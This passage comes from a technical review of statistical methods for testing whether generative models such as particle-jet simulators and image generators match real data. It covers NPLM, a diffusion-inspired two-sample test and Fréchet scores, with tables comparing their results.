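
The first sum measures how much f improves the fit to the tested data. The second sum prevents f from improving the fit by raising the density everywhere.

NPLM computes its statistic t on the data it learned from, so all the data contribute to both learning and testing. But chance patterns then make t positive even when the distributions are equal. In one example with four variables, t averaged about 98 under the null hypothesis. To set the threshold, the tester must therefore repeat the entire training on many samples drawn from the reference distribution, which can take hundreds of runs.

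*Learning to Validate Generative Models* applies NPLM to FlowSim, a fast simulator that describes each particle jet with 16 numbers. The reference was a million jets from a conventional simulation. The table gives the median result as a Z-score, which expresses a one-sided p-value in standard deviations of a normal distribution. A Z-score of 3 corresponds to a p-value of about 0.001.

| FlowSim jets tested | Median Z-score |
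|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.3 |
| 10,000 | 1.0 |
| 20,000 | 1.6 |
| 50,000 | 3.8 |
| 100,000 | 7.1 |
| 200,000 | 11.8 |

According to this test, a physicist could generate about 10,000 jets before FlowSim's errors became noticeable. The largest Z-scores are less certain than they look, because each threshold came from only 200 simulated samples, too few to estimate a p-value below about 0.005 directly. For smaller p-values, the paper fits a chi-square curve to the 200 values and extrapolates. The curve fits well, but the paper doesn't explain why it should.

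The paper also used NPLM on flows trained to imitate mixtures of normal distributions. Raising the number of training observations from 100,000 to 500,000 lowered the median Z-score from 9.9 to 1.9 with 4 variables, and from 15.0 to 3.1 with 30. These experiments compare models rather than tests, so they don't show whether NPLM has more power than other tests.

NPLM has the advantage that its function f shows where the model is wrong. In the paper, the 1 percent of generated points with the highest scores showed that a poorly trained flow did not accurately reproduce the tails of the distribution or the correlations there. The SIGMA test also checks for a distortion of the reference density, but it subtracts the part that uncertainty in the fit could explain.

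### A test built from a generative process

English and colleagues take an idea from diffusion and related models, which move gradually from one distribution to another. They choose a random observation from each sample, A and B, and blend three quarters of the one from A with one quarter of the one from B, plus some noise. They then do the same with the proportions reversed. If A and B come from the same distribution, the two kinds of blend also have the same distribution, so any difference between them is evidence against the null hypothesis.

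The test requires no training. Each pair of observations contributes one noise-shaped bump to the density of the blends, so with n observations per sample, the tester can write each density as an average of n² bumps. The statistic is the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two densities, which is 0 if they are equal and ln 2 if they don't overlap. The tester sets the threshold by shuffling the observations between A and B. The noise level acts much like a kernel's width, and the test combines several levels.

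The table gives the test's power at the 5 percent level, estimated from 1,000 repetitions. The cluster data come from the nine clusters described above, with 270 observations per sample. The digit data are images reduced to 49 pixels each, with 200 images per sample. The second digit sample has no fours, sixes or eights.

| Test | Clusters | Digits |
|---|---|---|
| Generative process | 0.93 | 0.77 |
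| MMDAgg | 0.77 | 0.59 |
| MMD-FUSE, also with many kernels | 0.76 | 0.62 |
| One Gaussian kernel, width chosen on half the data | 0.39 | 0.09 |
| One Gaussian kernel, width chosen on extra data | 0.85 | 0.16 |
| Random-forest classifier, trained on half the data | 0.34 | 0.43 |
| AutoTST, an automated classifier test, trained on half the data | 0.32 | 0.53 |

In the cluster experiment, choosing the kernel width on half of the data left too few observations for the test. Its power was less than half of what it was when extra data were used to choose the width. The single-kernel results for digits may reflect the way English and colleagues scaled the pixels. They divided each pixel by its median difference between images, or by 0.0001 if that difference was smaller, which gives very large weight to pixels that are nearly always black.

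The new test's power requires extra computation. The divergence has no simple formula, so the implementation estimated it at 256 random points for each noise level and recomputed it for 1,999 shuffles. With specially designed noise, the test achieves the best worst-case detection rate for smooth densities, but that rate still worsens as variables are added. The proof requires a smoothness s above 3d/4, which is 36.75 for the 49-pixel images. English and colleagues left experiments with more dimensions for later work.

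### Fréchet scores

Developers of image generators usually report a score instead of a test. The most common is the Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID. The Inception network, which was trained to classify photographs, first turns each real and generated image into a list of numbers called features. FID then treats both sets of features as if they were normally distributed, with means μ₁ and μ₂ and covariance matrices Σ₁ and Σ₂, and computes

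FID = |μ₁ − μ₂|² + trace(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2·(Σ₁Σ₂)^(1/2))

With a single feature, FID is the squared difference between the means plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. It is quick to compute, but Xu and Reinert object that it provides no significance test of whether a model is good enough.

Two samples of real images would also have a positive FID, because their means and covariances differ by chance. With 2,048 independent features of variance 1 and 10,000 images in each sample, differences between the means alone add about 0.41. A score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the sample size. Kansal and colleagues reduce this bias by computing the Fréchet distance at several sample sizes and extrapolating to an infinite sample. A tester could also get a p-value by shuffling the images, as Stone suggests.

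The Fréchet distance can't detect differences that leave the means and covariances of the features unchanged. For example, a feature that is −1 or +1 with equal probability has a Fréchet distance of zero from a standard normal feature. Kansal and colleagues confirmed this by comparing a two-variable normal distribution with two mixtures that had the same means and covariances. The Fréchet distance was 1.3 standard deviations above its usual value for one mixture and no higher than usual for the other. MMD with a fourth-order polynomial kernel was 2.3 and 16 standard deviations above its usual value for the same two mixtures.

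On particle jets, however, the Fréchet distance was the most sensitive measure they tried. They described each jet with 36 physical quantities and calculated how many standard deviations each measure rose above its value for undistorted jets:

| Distortion | Fréchet | MMD | Wasserstein |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jet masses blurred | 580 | 30 | 6 |
| Heaviest jets missing | 66 | 6 | 0.06 |
| All particle measurements blurred | 610 | 70 | 14 |
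| Particle momenta too high | 830 | 360 | 4 |

These distortions change means and covariances, which suits the Fréchet distance. The comparison also favors fast methods, because Kansal and colleagues used the largest sample they had tried for each measure, and the Wasserstein distance became impractical beyond a few thousand jets. The Fréchet distance also helped rank models. It was 0.00030 for one jet generator and 0.00066 for another, against 0.00008 for real jets, while MMD could not separate the two generators.

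Stone's 2026 comparison was less favorable. The Fréchet score did not respond when zeros disappeared from the handwritten digits, and it failed to detect the model that copied its training data. A newer score, the Feature Likelihood Divergence, detected the copying but improved slightly as digits became more blended, when it should have worsened. Stone seems to have computed both scores from the raw data rather than from a network's features, so the results are better evidence about the formulas than about how the scores perform in their usual use on photographs.

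Learned features can make a test more sensitive by removing irrelevant variation, but the test then can't detect errors that don't affect those features. Kansal and colleagues repeated their Fréchet calculations with features from ParticleNet instead of the 36 physical quantities. The result for blurred particle measurements rose from 610 to 3,320 standard deviations, while the result for blurred jet masses fell from 580 to 98.
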